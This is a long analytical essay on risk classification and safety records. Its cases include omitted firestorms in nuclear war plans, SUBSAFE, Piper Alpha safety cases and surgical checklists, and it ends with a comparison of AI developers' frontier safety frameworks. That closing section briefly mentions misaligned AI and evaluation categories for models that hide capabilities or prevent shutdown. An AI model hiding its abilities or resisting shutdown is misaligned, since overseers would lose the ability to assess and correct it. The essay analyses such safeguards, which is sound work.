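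Neutral terms make useful distinctions. This is a better argument for them than the strategists' defence, as Cohn reports it, that they were being objective and realistic while their critics were too emotional. "Countervalue" is a bland word for burning cities, but it separates attacks on cities from attacks on weapons, and a person who wants to rule out the first kind needs a term for it. Neutral terms also let people who disagree about policy work through the same problem without first arguing about each other's morals.

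Cohn doubted that more graphic words would change much. The idea of a "limited nuclear war", for example, assumes that leaders will stay calm, know exactly what has hit them and still be able to give orders. Blunter language would not make that assumption any more realistic. She also suspected that governments mostly chose their weapons for other reasons and used strategic language to justify the choice afterwards.

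### Fire left out of the war plans

The historian Lynn Eden studied a case in which a technical habit affected American nuclear war plans. A nuclear explosion knocks buildings down with *blast*, a wave of high-pressure air followed by violent winds. Its heat also starts fires over a wide area, and these can merge into a mass fire, or firestorm. For decades, planners calculated blast damage but never systematically included damage from fire.

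In her book *Whole World on Fire*, Eden explains this with the *organizational frame*, her term for an organisation's usual way of defining and solving problems. Burr's *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (2004) summarises her argument and publishes some of the documents. The Air Force's interest in blast came from the bombing campaigns of the Second World War, and studies of Hiroshima and Nagasaki reinforced it. By the early 1950s its analysts were giving targets "vulnerability numbers", which helped them predict blast damage quite accurately. They used nuclear tests to refine the system. Before a well-known test in March 1953, the testers made a house highly fire-resistant to measure the blast better.

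Each round of work gave the analysts better data on blast but little on fire, so blast looked like something an expert could calculate and fire looked like a matter of luck. The choice of experts also contributed. The physicist Harold Brode, who worked on blast for decades and later studied fire, recalls in *Book Review on Fire* (Brode, 2005) that civil engineers helped develop the targeting methods but no comparable fire experts did.

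Eden (2004) argues in *City on Fire* that by counting only blast damage, planners could demand far more weapons than they needed. Suppose a planner wants at least a 90 percent chance of destroying a factory, and the blast from one bomb gives 70 percent. The planner assigns a second bomb, which raises the chance to 91 percent if each bomb works or fails independently. If fire would have raised the first bomb's chance to 90 percent, the second was unnecessary.

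Several senior officials noticed the problem when the first unified American war plan appeared in 1960. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, told his officers it was "certain that there will be many firestorms" beyond the area of blast damage. George Kistiakowsky, the White House science adviser, told President Eisenhower that the planners had measured damage only by blast. Burke had a reason to criticise the plan, since the Navy was competing with the Air Force for control of nuclear planning, but Kistiakowsky made much the same criticism. The planning staff replied in June 1961 that firestorms "may or may not occur", and continued to leave them out.

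Whether that reply was cautious depends on what the calculation was for. Ignoring an effect that might not happen is prudent if a planner wants to be sure of destroying a factory, but if a president wants to know how many people an attack will kill, ignoring fire makes the estimate too low. The planners didn't know how much damage fire would do, and by leaving it out they in effect assumed that it would do none.

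### How large was the understatement?

Eden has estimated that mass fires double the damage from modern nuclear weapons, and she calls this a "very conservative estimate". In her example, a 300-kiloton bomb explodes 1,500 feet above the Pentagon, and fire engulfs roughly 40 to 65 square miles, a much larger area than the blast destroys. She cites a 1990 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, which estimated that fire damage reached two to five times as far as blast damage. That would mean 4 to 25 times the area, because area increases with the square of distance.

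These estimates differ widely and depend on the weapon, the weather and what counts as damage. Fire would do little to a missile in a concrete silo, so the understatement mainly concerns cities, factories and other targets that burn.

### Was fire really harder to predict?

The physicist Peter Zimmerman thinks the planners had a simpler reason to leave fire out. In his review of Eden's *Whole World on Fire* (Zimmerman, 2005), he says that nobody had a reliable way to calculate mass fires until the 1980s. He blames inertia and accuses Eden of imagining a conspiracy, pointing out that Hans Bethe had published maps of the effects of large bombs in *Scientific American* in 1950.

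Eden's explanation, as Burr describes it, is also largely about inertia, so the two explanations are closer than Zimmerman suggests. Brode, who defends Eden's book, also doubts that there was a conspiracy. But one document suggests that somebody suppressed inconvenient work. In 1957, Navy captain John Morse wrote that the Pentagon had destroyed every copy of a study that criticised planners for overlooking "bonus" effects. Morse mentioned fallout but not fire, so this is only indirect evidence about firestorms.

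Zimmerman also says that blast destroyed a far larger area of Hiroshima than fire did. Brode disagrees, noting that American survey teams there complained that fire damage made blast damage harder to assess. The Cipher Brief reports that of the buildings destroyed or damaged, 63 percent were completely destroyed by fire and only 5 percent by blast alone. But blast could have wrecked many of the buildings before they burned, so these figures don't settle the disagreement.

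Zimmerman is probably right that planners in 1960 could not have calculated fire damage as well as blast damage. But they lacked a method partly because nobody had worked as hard on fire as on blast, and Brode thinks equal effort might have changed the early plans. Rough estimates were also possible. In 1952, analysts at RAND, the Air Force's research organisation, wrote that a five-megaton bomb on a city should be expected to cause a firestorm up to four miles away.

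By 1983 Brode and a colleague were arguing that planners could predict fire damage "with useful consistency". The military paid for more of this work, then cancelled it in the early 1990s. Vice-Admiral Michael Colley, the planning staff's deputy director, said that "fire is gravy" and that there was no particular need to measure it. Outside the military, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, had concluded that there was "no basis for estimating" the probability of a mass fire, in a study that Atomic Archive reproduces as *The Effects of Nuclear War*. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) still lists fire among the more uncertain parts of the subject. This uncertainty is a good reason to give a wide range for fire damage, but it doesn't justify using zero.

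### "Significant" on a *Columbia* slide

Engineers assessing the foam strike on *Columbia* used a model called Crater to estimate how deeply foam might cut into the shuttle's heat shield tiles. They presented the results in slides to managers who already regarded foam strikes as a maintenance matter. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reproduced one slide in its report, with a critique by Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information.

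In the slide's title, the engineers described the test data as showing "conservatism". They meant that the Crater model had predicted more damage than small pieces of foam had caused in tests. A manager could reasonably conclude that the real damage would be milder than the prediction. The engineers gave the sizes only in the last line: about 1,920 cubic inches for the foam that hit *Columbia*, and 3 cubic inches for the test piece. The foam that hit *Columbia* was 640 times larger, and at the same density and speed it would have hit with 640 times the energy. Tests on the small pieces were weak evidence that the model would also overpredict the damage from such a large one.

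The engineers used "significant" or "significantly" five times on this slide. They used it to describe how much Crater had overestimated damage in the tests, the energy foam needed to break through a tile's hard coating, and the damage foam could do once it had broken through. In the line just above the two sizes, they used it for the difference between the flight and the tests. That difference was a factor of 640, but a reader skimming the slide had no way to tell this from the word.

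The board thought a senior manager could easily read the slide without realising that the crew's lives were at risk. A careful reader could still have worked out the danger, because the engineers also wrote that small increases in energy could cause much more damage once foam got through the coating. A better title would have been "The foam was 640 times larger than the test piece, so we don't know whether the model applies".

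It is unclear whether a better slide would have saved the crew, because the fatal hole was in a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing, not in the tiles. A blunter title might still have helped the engineers get the photographs they wanted.

### What readers take "unlikely" to mean

Words for probability cause similar trouble, and researchers have tested them in experiments. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, gives such words fixed meanings. In its 2007 report, "unlikely" meant a probability below 33 percent, "very unlikely" below 10 percent and "very likely" above 90 percent.

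Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked people to read sentences from an IPCC report and put numbers on the probability terms. The readers' answers differed significantly from the official meanings, even when they had the IPCC's guide.

Budescu (2016) describes a later experiment in 24 countries, in which researchers randomly assigned readers to two groups. One group saw the IPCC's sentences as printed, along with the table of definitions. The other saw the numbers inside each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Readers gave their best estimate of the probability the IPCC meant, with lower and upper bounds. In every country, they interpreted the words as much closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Putting the numbers in the sentence brought their estimates closer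 to the official meanings.

So these readers thought an "unlikely" event was more likely than the authors did, which suggests that vague words don't always make a hazard seem smaller. The more serious problem for a safety committee is that its members can agree on a word while disagreeing about the risk. Suppose one member takes "unlikely" to mean 5 percent and another 30 percent. Both are within the IPCC's definition, but for an accident that would kill 1,000 people, the first expects 50 deaths on average and the second expects 300.

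Negative words seem especially unreliable. Smithson, Budescu and colleagues (2011), in *Never Say "Not"*, reanalysed the 2009 data and found that negative wording made people's judgements worse. This is a concern for hazard logs, where teams describe most serious accidents with words such as "unlikely" and "improbable".

One remedy is to define the words as people already use them. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, derived numerical ranges this way, and these worked better than the IPCC's. Engineers who use the same scale every week may also be more consistent than members of the public reading about the climate. But since a separate table of definitions didn't solve the problem, a hazard log should probably give the number each time, for example "Improbable (less than one in a million)". If the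 team has no evidence for the number, it should write that the rating is a judgement and explain its basis.

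## Cases in which classification and paperwork changed behaviour

Most of the records described so far failed. To learn whether records can reduce danger, we need cases where one seems to have worked, preferably with figures from before and after.

### The loss of the *Thresher*

On 10 April 1963 the American nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people on board. Nobody knows the exact cause, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), testimony to Congress by the officer then in charge of the Navy's submarine safety requirements, gives the likely sequence. A pipe joint failed and sea water flooded the engine room. Spray short-circuited electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor and left the submarine without propulsion. The crew tried to force water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air system froze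 and blocked the pipes.

The Navy already had a warning. The *Thresher* had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last overhaul, the shipyard inspected 145 of them with a new ultrasonic technique, on the understanding that this would not delay the submarine. About 14 percent were substandard. If the other joints were similar, the *Thresher* went to sea with more than 400 bad ones.

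### What SUBSAFE certifies

The Navy set up its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, less than two months later. Its only purpose is to keep water out of a submarine and to make sure the submarine can surface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. The Navy certifies the design, material, workmanship and testing of every part that matters to SUBSAFE's purpose.

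Certification depends on what the Navy calls *objective quality evidence*, such as a signed weld form, an ultrasonic test result or a record of a pressure test. A part without this evidence can't be certified, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". If an excellent welder makes a perfect joint but somebody loses the inspection form, the shipyard has to produce new evidence or ask for a waiver. This wastes effort on that joint, but it means that missing evidence counts against certifying the submarine. The engineers who wanted photographs of *Columbia*'s wing faced the opposite rule, because they had to show that the danger justified taking them.

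The decision involves three separate parts of the organisation. The program manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule, presents the evidence to a senior certifying official. The technical authority, which sets the engineering standards, and the safety office must both attend and agree. Any of the three can stop the process until the problem is resolved. The technical authority also decides on waivers, which Sullivan says are exceptions. After sea trials, officials review the submarine again before it can operate without restrictions.

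The paperwork continues while the submarine is in service. Anyone who opens up a certified system has to sign for the work and for the tests afterwards. The submarine keeps its full diving privileges only if it passes regular inspections. Auditors check samples of finished work and visit shipyards, engineering offices and Navy headquarters. At annual training, staff listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

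### Did SUBSAFE cause the improvement?

The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. (The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, which calls SUBSAFE "wildly successful", puts the rate at one every two to three years.) In the next 40 years the Navy lost only the *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 and was not SUBSAFE-certified. No American submarine sank at sea in the two decades after Sullivan's testimony.

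Luck can't plausibly explain a change this large. At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines in those 40 years, and its chance of losing no more than one would have been about one in 40,000. But most of the earlier losses involved much more primitive boats. The Navy lost three submarines in the roughly 18 years after the Second World War, the last of them the *Thresher*. At that rate, the chance of losing no more than one in 40 years is about one in 100. The *Cochino* had a battery fire, and the *Stickleback* was hit by a ship. Only the loss of the *Thresher* was clearly the kind of accident that SUBSAFE was meant to prevent, and one accident is too few to calculate a reliable rate.

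Nuclear submarines also replaced diesel ones, whose large batteries could burn or give off explosive gas. The Navy limited diving depths immediately after the accident and improved the piping and ballast systems. Britain's Royal Navy, which had its own safety arrangements, has never lost a nuclear submarine. The Soviet navy lost several, mostly after fires or explosions, so nuclear propulsion alone doesn't explain the American record.

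The programme also had failures. In the mid-1980s, reviewers found complacency, and some people had begun to treat the standards as goals instead of requirements. The audits exposed this decline before another submarine sank, which counts in their favour, but 20 years of signed forms had not prevented it. False records also went undetected for decades. In 2021 Elaine Thomas, a former metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, admitted that she had falsified strength tests on steel castings for Navy submarines. A colleague had noticed altered records in 2017.

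SUBSAFE probably prevented some accidents, because it forced shipyards to find and repair the kind of joint that probably sank the *Thresher*. It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to the records. The Navy needed better joints and used the forms to check that it had them.

### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

The fire that killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988 began with a failure of paperwork. The day shift had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate. The permit recording this was separate from the permit for work on the pump itself, and the night shift, who didn't know the valve was missing, started the pump. Gas leaked past the plate and exploded.

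Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that the operator of every platform write a safety case, and that regulation of offshore safety move from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The new rules took effect in 1993. Since the end of November 1995, it has been illegal to run a platform until HSE has accepted its safety case.

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reports that by March 1995 HSE assessors had raised 13 problems that operators had to solve before HSE would accept their safety cases, and another 575 that might prevent acceptance. In response, operators installed new equipment, analysed hazards more rigorously and gave escape routes better fire protection. This is fairly direct evidence that the assessors' objections changed the platforms as well as the documents.

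The evaluation's estimate of the benefit is weaker, partly because it relies on calculations from the operators' own safety cases rather than recorded deaths. For 13 installations with enough data, the expected number of deaths fell from 4 a year before the planned improvements to 1.19 afterwards, a reduction of 70 percent. Three old platforms accounted for most of the reduction. HSE also warned that it had several causes, including technical changes companies made soon after the fire and a 1989 rule requiring emergency shutdown valves on pipelines. Nine of the 21 companies in a survey said the safety-case rules had directly influenced how they managed safety. Most of the others gave more credit to the Cullen report.

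In the same evaluation's survey of 1,102 offshore workers, about 72 percent felt more confident that risks were being managed because every installation would need an accepted safety case. But almost one in four thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE to the company. The workers' confidence may have been justified, but for many it can't have come from understanding what a safety case was.

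### Are there fewer leaks?

Oil and gas leaks, which the industry calls *hydrocarbon releases*, can start fires like Piper Alpha's. HSE has collected reports of them since October 1992. HSE's *Hydrocarbon releases system* traces this to a recommendation Cullen made after the fire, so there is no earlier series to compare the data with.

Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made*, analysed releases from 1995 to 2011. After they allowed for the number of installations and their age, type, location and water depth, releases fell by 3.2 percent a year. They think this reflects the commitment of companies and the regulator under the safety-case rules. But when they added the price of oil, the estimated fall shrank to 0.8 percent a year and was no longer statistically significant. In a second model, which copes better with very uneven counts, adding the price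 made the estimated fall steeper, but it was not statistically significant either. Oil became much more expensive over the same years, so the effect of the price is hard to separate from the effect of time.

Their year-by-year estimates show releases staying within about 8 percent of the 1995 level up to 2004, then falling to around 40 percent below it by 2008. (The estimate for 2011 is almost five times the 1995 level, which looks like a problem with the data.) The first safety cases are unlikely to have caused a fall that began ten years after the rules took effect. The timing fits better with a large inspection programme that HSE ran between 2004 and 2007, which concentrated on how well operators maintained the equipment that prevents or limits major accidents.

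The most serious releases, which safety cases are mainly supposed to prevent, may have followed a different trend. WiredGov's *Offshore hydrocarbon releases down in 2001/2* (2003) reports 241 releases that year, with substantial falls in the "major" and "significant" categories over the previous three years. In HSE's *Offshore Statistics & Regulatory Activity Report 2021* (2022), releases in those two categories fell from 47 in 2012 to 16 in 2021. However, the total number of releases relative to production was the same in both years, partly because the rules on what to report had changed.

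The trend has been uneven. Provisional figures that HSE published in 2013 showed total releases at a record low but major releases rising, according to Energy Voice's *HSE admits more to be done as number of serious leaks rises*. Around the thirtieth anniversary of the fire, the Society of Petroleum Engineers reported HSE's warning that operators had come "perilously close to disaster". OEUK's *Quarterly HCR Stats Q4 2023* (2024) lists two major releases in 2022 and none in 2023, although HSE had yet to classify two. OEUK's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2025* (2026) gives unvalidated totals of 92 releases in 2024 and 67 in 2025, none of them major.

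The severity categories also need careful interpretation. In 2025, a gas release of 6,890 kilograms was listed as minor and one of 0.05 kilograms as significant. Severity depends on more than weight, and one of these entries may be a mistake. New rules can also change how much companies report. Loughney, Wang and colleagues studied 511 collisions between ships and platforms from 1971 to 2017 and found a link between the number reported and the introduction of safety-case rules.

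The absence of another fire like Piper Alpha in Britain is weak evidence that the British rules work. Britain had one such fire in roughly the first 20 years of production, and at that rate there is about a one in six chance of going 35 years without another. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* defends safety cases but accepts that it is difficult to show they prevented accidents. The strongest evidence for the rules is therefore the list of faults that operators corrected because HSE could refuse to let them operate.

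### An asteroid reaches level 3

Astronomers use the *Torino scale*, adopted in 1999, to tell the public how worrying an asteroid or comet is. Like a risk matrix, it combines probability and severity, but it puts numbers on both, using the chance that the object will hit the Earth in the next 100 years and the energy of the impact. Level 0 means no real danger, level 3 means at least a 1 percent chance of a collision that could devastate a local area, and level 10 means a certain collision that could threaten civilisation.

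A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. Over several weeks, astronomers measured its position, worked out which orbits fitted the measurements, and calculated what share of those orbits would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. They estimated its size from its brightness, which gave only a rough range of 40 to 90 metres because a large dark rock can look as bright as a small pale one. For the same density and speed, energy rises with the cube of the diameter, so a 90-metre asteroid would hit with about 11 times the energy of a 40-metre one.

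The probability passed 1 percent on 27 January 2025, which put the asteroid at level 3 on the Torino scale. Only Apophis, which briefly reached level 4 in 2004, has been rated higher. Two international groups had already agreed how to respond. The International Asteroid Warning Network issues a warning when an object larger than 10 metres has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting the Earth, and it did so on 29 January. A group of space agencies considers possible missions if the object is also larger than 50 metres and could hit within 50 years. It discussed the asteroid and decided to wait for more measurements. These numerical rules triggered the actions, rather than the Torino level, but both used the same 1 percent threshold.

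Astronomers then followed the asteroid with some of the world's largest telescopes. The probability of an impact rose to 3.1 percent on 18 February. Such a rise is common when an asteroid is going to miss. Suppose the measurements show only that the asteroid will cross the Earth's path somewhere along a line 1,270,000 kilometres long, with every point equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so the chance of a hit is 1 percent. If better measurements shorten the line to 425,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3 percent. Once the line is short enough to exclude the Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing.

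New measurements halved the impact probability on 19 February and reduced it to about 0.004 percent by 24 February, when the asteroid returned to level 0. In March, astronomers used heat measurements from the James Webb Space Telescope to estimate its size at about 60 metres.

The rating rose and fell with the evidence, and the first actions were quick and cheap. It helped that nobody stood to profit from a low number. Several teams calculated the risk independently from public measurements. Under the official description of level 3, new observations will most likely bring the object down to level 0, so nobody had to admit a mistake when the rating fell. But the episode doesn't show whether governments would pay for a space mission if the probability kept rising. The scale also covers only impacts on Earth, so it didn't reflect the asteroid's calculated chance of hitting the Moon, which rose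 to about 4 percent in 2025.

### The surgical checklist

Submarines sink too rarely for a good experiment on safety paperwork, but surgery is frequent enough to allow one. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud in three stages, before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. For example, they confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and check that nobody has left a sponge inside the patient.

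In 2009 Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues published a study of the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, rich and poor. They compared 3,733 patients before its introduction with 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and major complications fell from 11 to 7 percent.

In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, where the government had made hospitals report publicly on their use of surgical checklists. They compared more than 200,000 operations from the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. Complications barely changed, and deaths within 30 days went from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

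These results conflict less than they seem to. Urbach and colleagues' confidence interval runs from a 20 percent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 percent increase. That rules out anything like the halving in the first study, but not a smaller effect that would still be useful. If the checklist reduced deaths by 20 percent, it would have saved about 150 people in Ontario in those three months.

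The two studies also tested different things. The eight hospitals had agreed to take part, and local leaders trained the teams while researchers watched. Their results show what may be possible when people want a checklist to work. In Ontario, the researchers measured what happened when almost every hospital had to adopt one, often with less preparation. Lucian Leape, a surgeon who wrote an editorial on the Ontario study, thought the most likely explanation was that many teams weren't really using the checklist. Hospitals reported their own compliance as very high, but Urbach and colleagues had no observers in the operating rooms. Leape may be right, but the researchers couldn't tell from their data whether teams ignored the checklist or used it without much benefit.

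Neither study had a comparison group without the checklist over the same period, so other changes could have affected the results of both. This is a bigger problem for the first study because hospitals that join a safety project may improve in other ways. The Ontario hospitals treated many low-risk patients, so there were fewer deaths to prevent.

A better design is to introduce the checklist in a random order. Arvid Haugen and colleagues did this across five surgical specialties in two Norwegian hospitals and published the results in 2015. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 percent, which could have been chance. The staff knew when they were using the checklist, and two hospitals are a small sample, but this is the best evidence here that a formal record can itself reduce harm.

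### Conditions for a record that works

These cases suggest four conditions that may make a record useful:

- A category leads to a fixed action. A submarine without a certificate can't dive without restrictions, and a platform without an accepted safety case can't operate.
- The evidence can fail. A pressure test or a new measurement of an orbit can contradict what the organisation hopes is true.
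- An independent reader can stop the work, as HSE and the Navy's safety office can.
- The rating changes when the facts do, in either direction.

A fixed action does little if managers can keep waiving it, as they did with the launch constraint before *Challenger*. Independent review works only if the reviewer reads the document, which the Nimrod's adviser didn't. Organisations should lower a rating because they have learned more about the hazard, as with the asteroid. Another year without an accident is a much weaker reason.

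Nobody has tested these conditions separately. They are inferred from a few cases chosen because they seemed to go well, and it is easy to find common features in a small group of successes. The Norwegian trial tested a whole checklist, including the training and conversations that came with it. The surgical checklist is also evidence against one of the conditions, because it seems to have helped in Norway without an outside reader who could stop an operation. Outside readers may matter most where the people doing the work rarely see the consequences of a mistake.

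A regulator could test the effect of independent review by assigning reviewers to plants in random order, as the Norwegian researchers did with checklists. It could count how many dangerous faults each plant found and how many it repaired, rather than wait for a disaster.

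## How AI developers and regulators classify catastrophic risk

A North Sea oil platform can't operate until the regulator accepts its safety case. Some AI developers have similarly promised to limit what they do with a model based on what they learn about it, although they mostly write and enforce the rules themselves. A *frontier safety framework* is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it will test for and which safeguards it will add if it finds them. The frameworks apply to *frontier AI models*, general-purpose models that are among the most capable at the time. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

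### From a category to a safeguard

If a company worries that its next model could help somebody make a biological weapon, its staff begin by describing how the harm could come about. For example, a person with a science degree might want to release a virus but not know how to grow it. Most frameworks cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that greatly speeds up AI research.

The company then sets a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which it will add safeguards or stop. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the lowest threshold for weapons is the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The definition contains no number, so somebody has to decide how much help is significant.

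The company then tests the model, for example by asking it difficult laboratory questions or having it try to automate part of the work of acquiring a pathogen. The company can also run an uplift trial, in which some novices use the model and others don't. Suppose 20 people in each group attempt a laboratory task, and six succeed with the model and three without it. This would be weak evidence that the model helps, because even if it made no difference, at least six of the nine successes would fall in the model's group nearly a quarter of the time. Larger trials would give stronger evidence, but they are slow and expensive.

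Staff then judge whether the model has reached the threshold. A low score can mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision.

If the model is over the threshold, the company applies the matching safeguards. Anthropic's include classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them. The company also has to protect the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its output, because a thief could run a stolen copy without the classifiers.

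Like NASA's criticality ratings for shuttle parts, a capability threshold does not include likelihood. It describes what a model could help someone do, but not how many people would try.

### Three companies' thresholds

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow these steps but differ in what they cover:

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
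|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |
| Levels | One threshold per danger | High and Critical | One or more "Critical Capability Levels" per danger |
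| Response | The company's own plan, printed beside stricter recommendations for the industry | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too | A safety case that a company body must approve before general release |

(A *misaligned* AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend.)

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so none obliges the company to respond to a cyber danger. Anthropic can still respond, and says that the policy doesn't cover every risk it works on. OpenAI has a threshold for cyberattacks, and in August 2026 it cited early evidence that a model might be Critical in this category as one of its reasons for strengthening safeguards (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*).

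The companies agree more closely about biological weapons. OpenAI's High level roughly covers models that help a novice create a known threat, and its Critical level includes models that help an expert create a highly dangerous new one. Anthropic draws much the same distinction between its two weapons thresholds.

Developers also compare each new model with a fixed, older baseline. OpenAI's baseline for novices is the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI, and for novel weapons Anthropic suggests the best models of 2023. This is a useful precaution because small increases in risk can add up. Suppose a novice has a 5 percent chance of success without AI, and each new model adds five percentage points. No model would look alarming compared with the one before it, but the sixth would give the novice a 35 percent chance. NASA had no fixed baseline when it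 judged each burnt O-ring against the last few flights.

There is an uncomfortable gap between Anthropic's two columns. For novel weapons, the company plans to extend its existing protections to more uses. It recommends that the industry go further and show that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to get dangerous help, which would probably require the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic is open about the difference and says it can't commit to the stricter standard alone, because less careful competitors would then set the pace.

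### Levels borrowed from biology laboratories

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, used AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on American biosafety levels. Biosafety level 1 laboratories work with microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill, while level 4 laboratories handle viruses such as Ebola, and their staff use sealed cabinets or wear air-supplied suits. Anthropic put a chess program at level 1 of its own scale and the language models of 2023 at level 2. Level 3 was for models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed some ability to act on their own. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

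Biologists use separate scales for organisms (risk groups) and laboratories (biosafety levels). Anthropic at first used one label for both a model and its safeguards. In October 2024 it redefined the label to mean only a set of safeguards.

AI risk levels differ from biosafety levels in other ways. A biologist usually knows which virus is in a vial before opening it, whereas a developer has to train a model before finding out what it can do. Biosafety rules also draw on decades of recorded laboratory infections, and a laboratory has to build its level 4 rooms before the virus arrives. Anthropic originally planned to prepare in advance too, by defining the tests for each level before it built models at the level below. It dropped this commitment in March 2025 because dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

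Since February 2026, Anthropic has used the levels only to describe safeguards for existing models. For future models, it asks what kind of argument a developer should be able to make, because it found lists of specific controls "overly rigid". In effect, it has moved from a checklist towards a safety case.

### How OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, covered cyberattacks, persuasion, models acting autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI rated each danger from Low to Critical, before and after safeguards. It would release a model only if the ratings after safeguards were Medium or lower.

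The version in the table, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), replaced it in April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI stopped distinguishing Low from Medium and added research categories for abilities such as hiding capabilities or preventing shutdown. OpenAI can now release a model with High capabilities if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This is less of a change than it sounds, because under both versions somebody at OpenAI has to judge whether the safeguards work.

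OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its risk framework tracks. The old framework rated a model Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI now tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. The company decided that persuasion didn't meet these criteria and said it would handle it through other rules, such as limits on using its models for political campaigning.

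In his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found OpenAI's argument for leaving persuasion out of its framework "entirely unpersuasive". He accepts that society has to deal with many kinds of persuasion, but thinks OpenAI should still watch for a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Google DeepMind seems to agree, since its framework includes harmful manipulation.

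The requirement that a danger be measurable is the most questionable of the five, although it has a practical purpose, because a company can't apply a threshold it can't test. American war planners left firestorms out of their damage estimates for a similar reason, even though firestorms would still have burned the cities. It would be safer to keep an unmeasurable danger on the main list, mark it as unmeasured, and make someone responsible for finding a test.

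### What the lists leave out

The MIT AI Risk Repository is meant to include every AI risk that others have listed. Peter Slattery and colleagues published it in August 2024 with 777 entries from 43 earlier classifications, and have added many more since. They sorted the entries into seven domains with 23 subdomains. The average source covered about a third of the subdomains, and the most thorough covered about 70 percent.

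OpenAI's three tracked categories fall within two of the seven domains, malicious use and failures of the AI system itself. The other five cover discrimination, privacy, misinformation, people's dependence on AI, and social and environmental damage. Much of this harm is not catastrophic, so a framework for catastrophes can reasonably leave it out. Some companies include a little of it anyway. METR found that the frameworks of Cohere and the chipmaker NVIDIA cover illegal discrimination.

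A few of the omissions are harder to defend, such as the concentration of power in a few hands and the gradual loss of human control over important decisions, both of which the repository includes. Either could do enormous damage without a test result ever crossing a threshold. OpenAI requires that a harm be immediate or irreversible, which makes it easy to leave out slow harms like these until they can no longer be reversed.

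The repository has the opposite weakness, because its entries have no ratings for likelihood or severity. A manager who read all of them still wouldn't know which risks to address first. The repository is probably most useful as a check on a shorter list. A company could write a sentence or two explaining why it had excluded each subdomain missing from its list, and readers could challenge the reasons.

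### A model without a system card

A framework applies only to the models a company decides it covers. On 14 April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", so OpenAI wouldn't publish a separate system card for it. OpenAI had advertised the model as a major improvement on its predecessor, GPT-4o, in programming and following instructions. On 16 April, OpenAI released o3, a more capable model, with a system card.

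Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in May that GPT-4.1 was no more intelligent than o3 and had done about as well as GPT-4o on the standard safety tests. This was a reasonable argument, because if a company has checked its strongest model for the ability to help make weapons, a weaker one is unlikely to add much danger of that kind.

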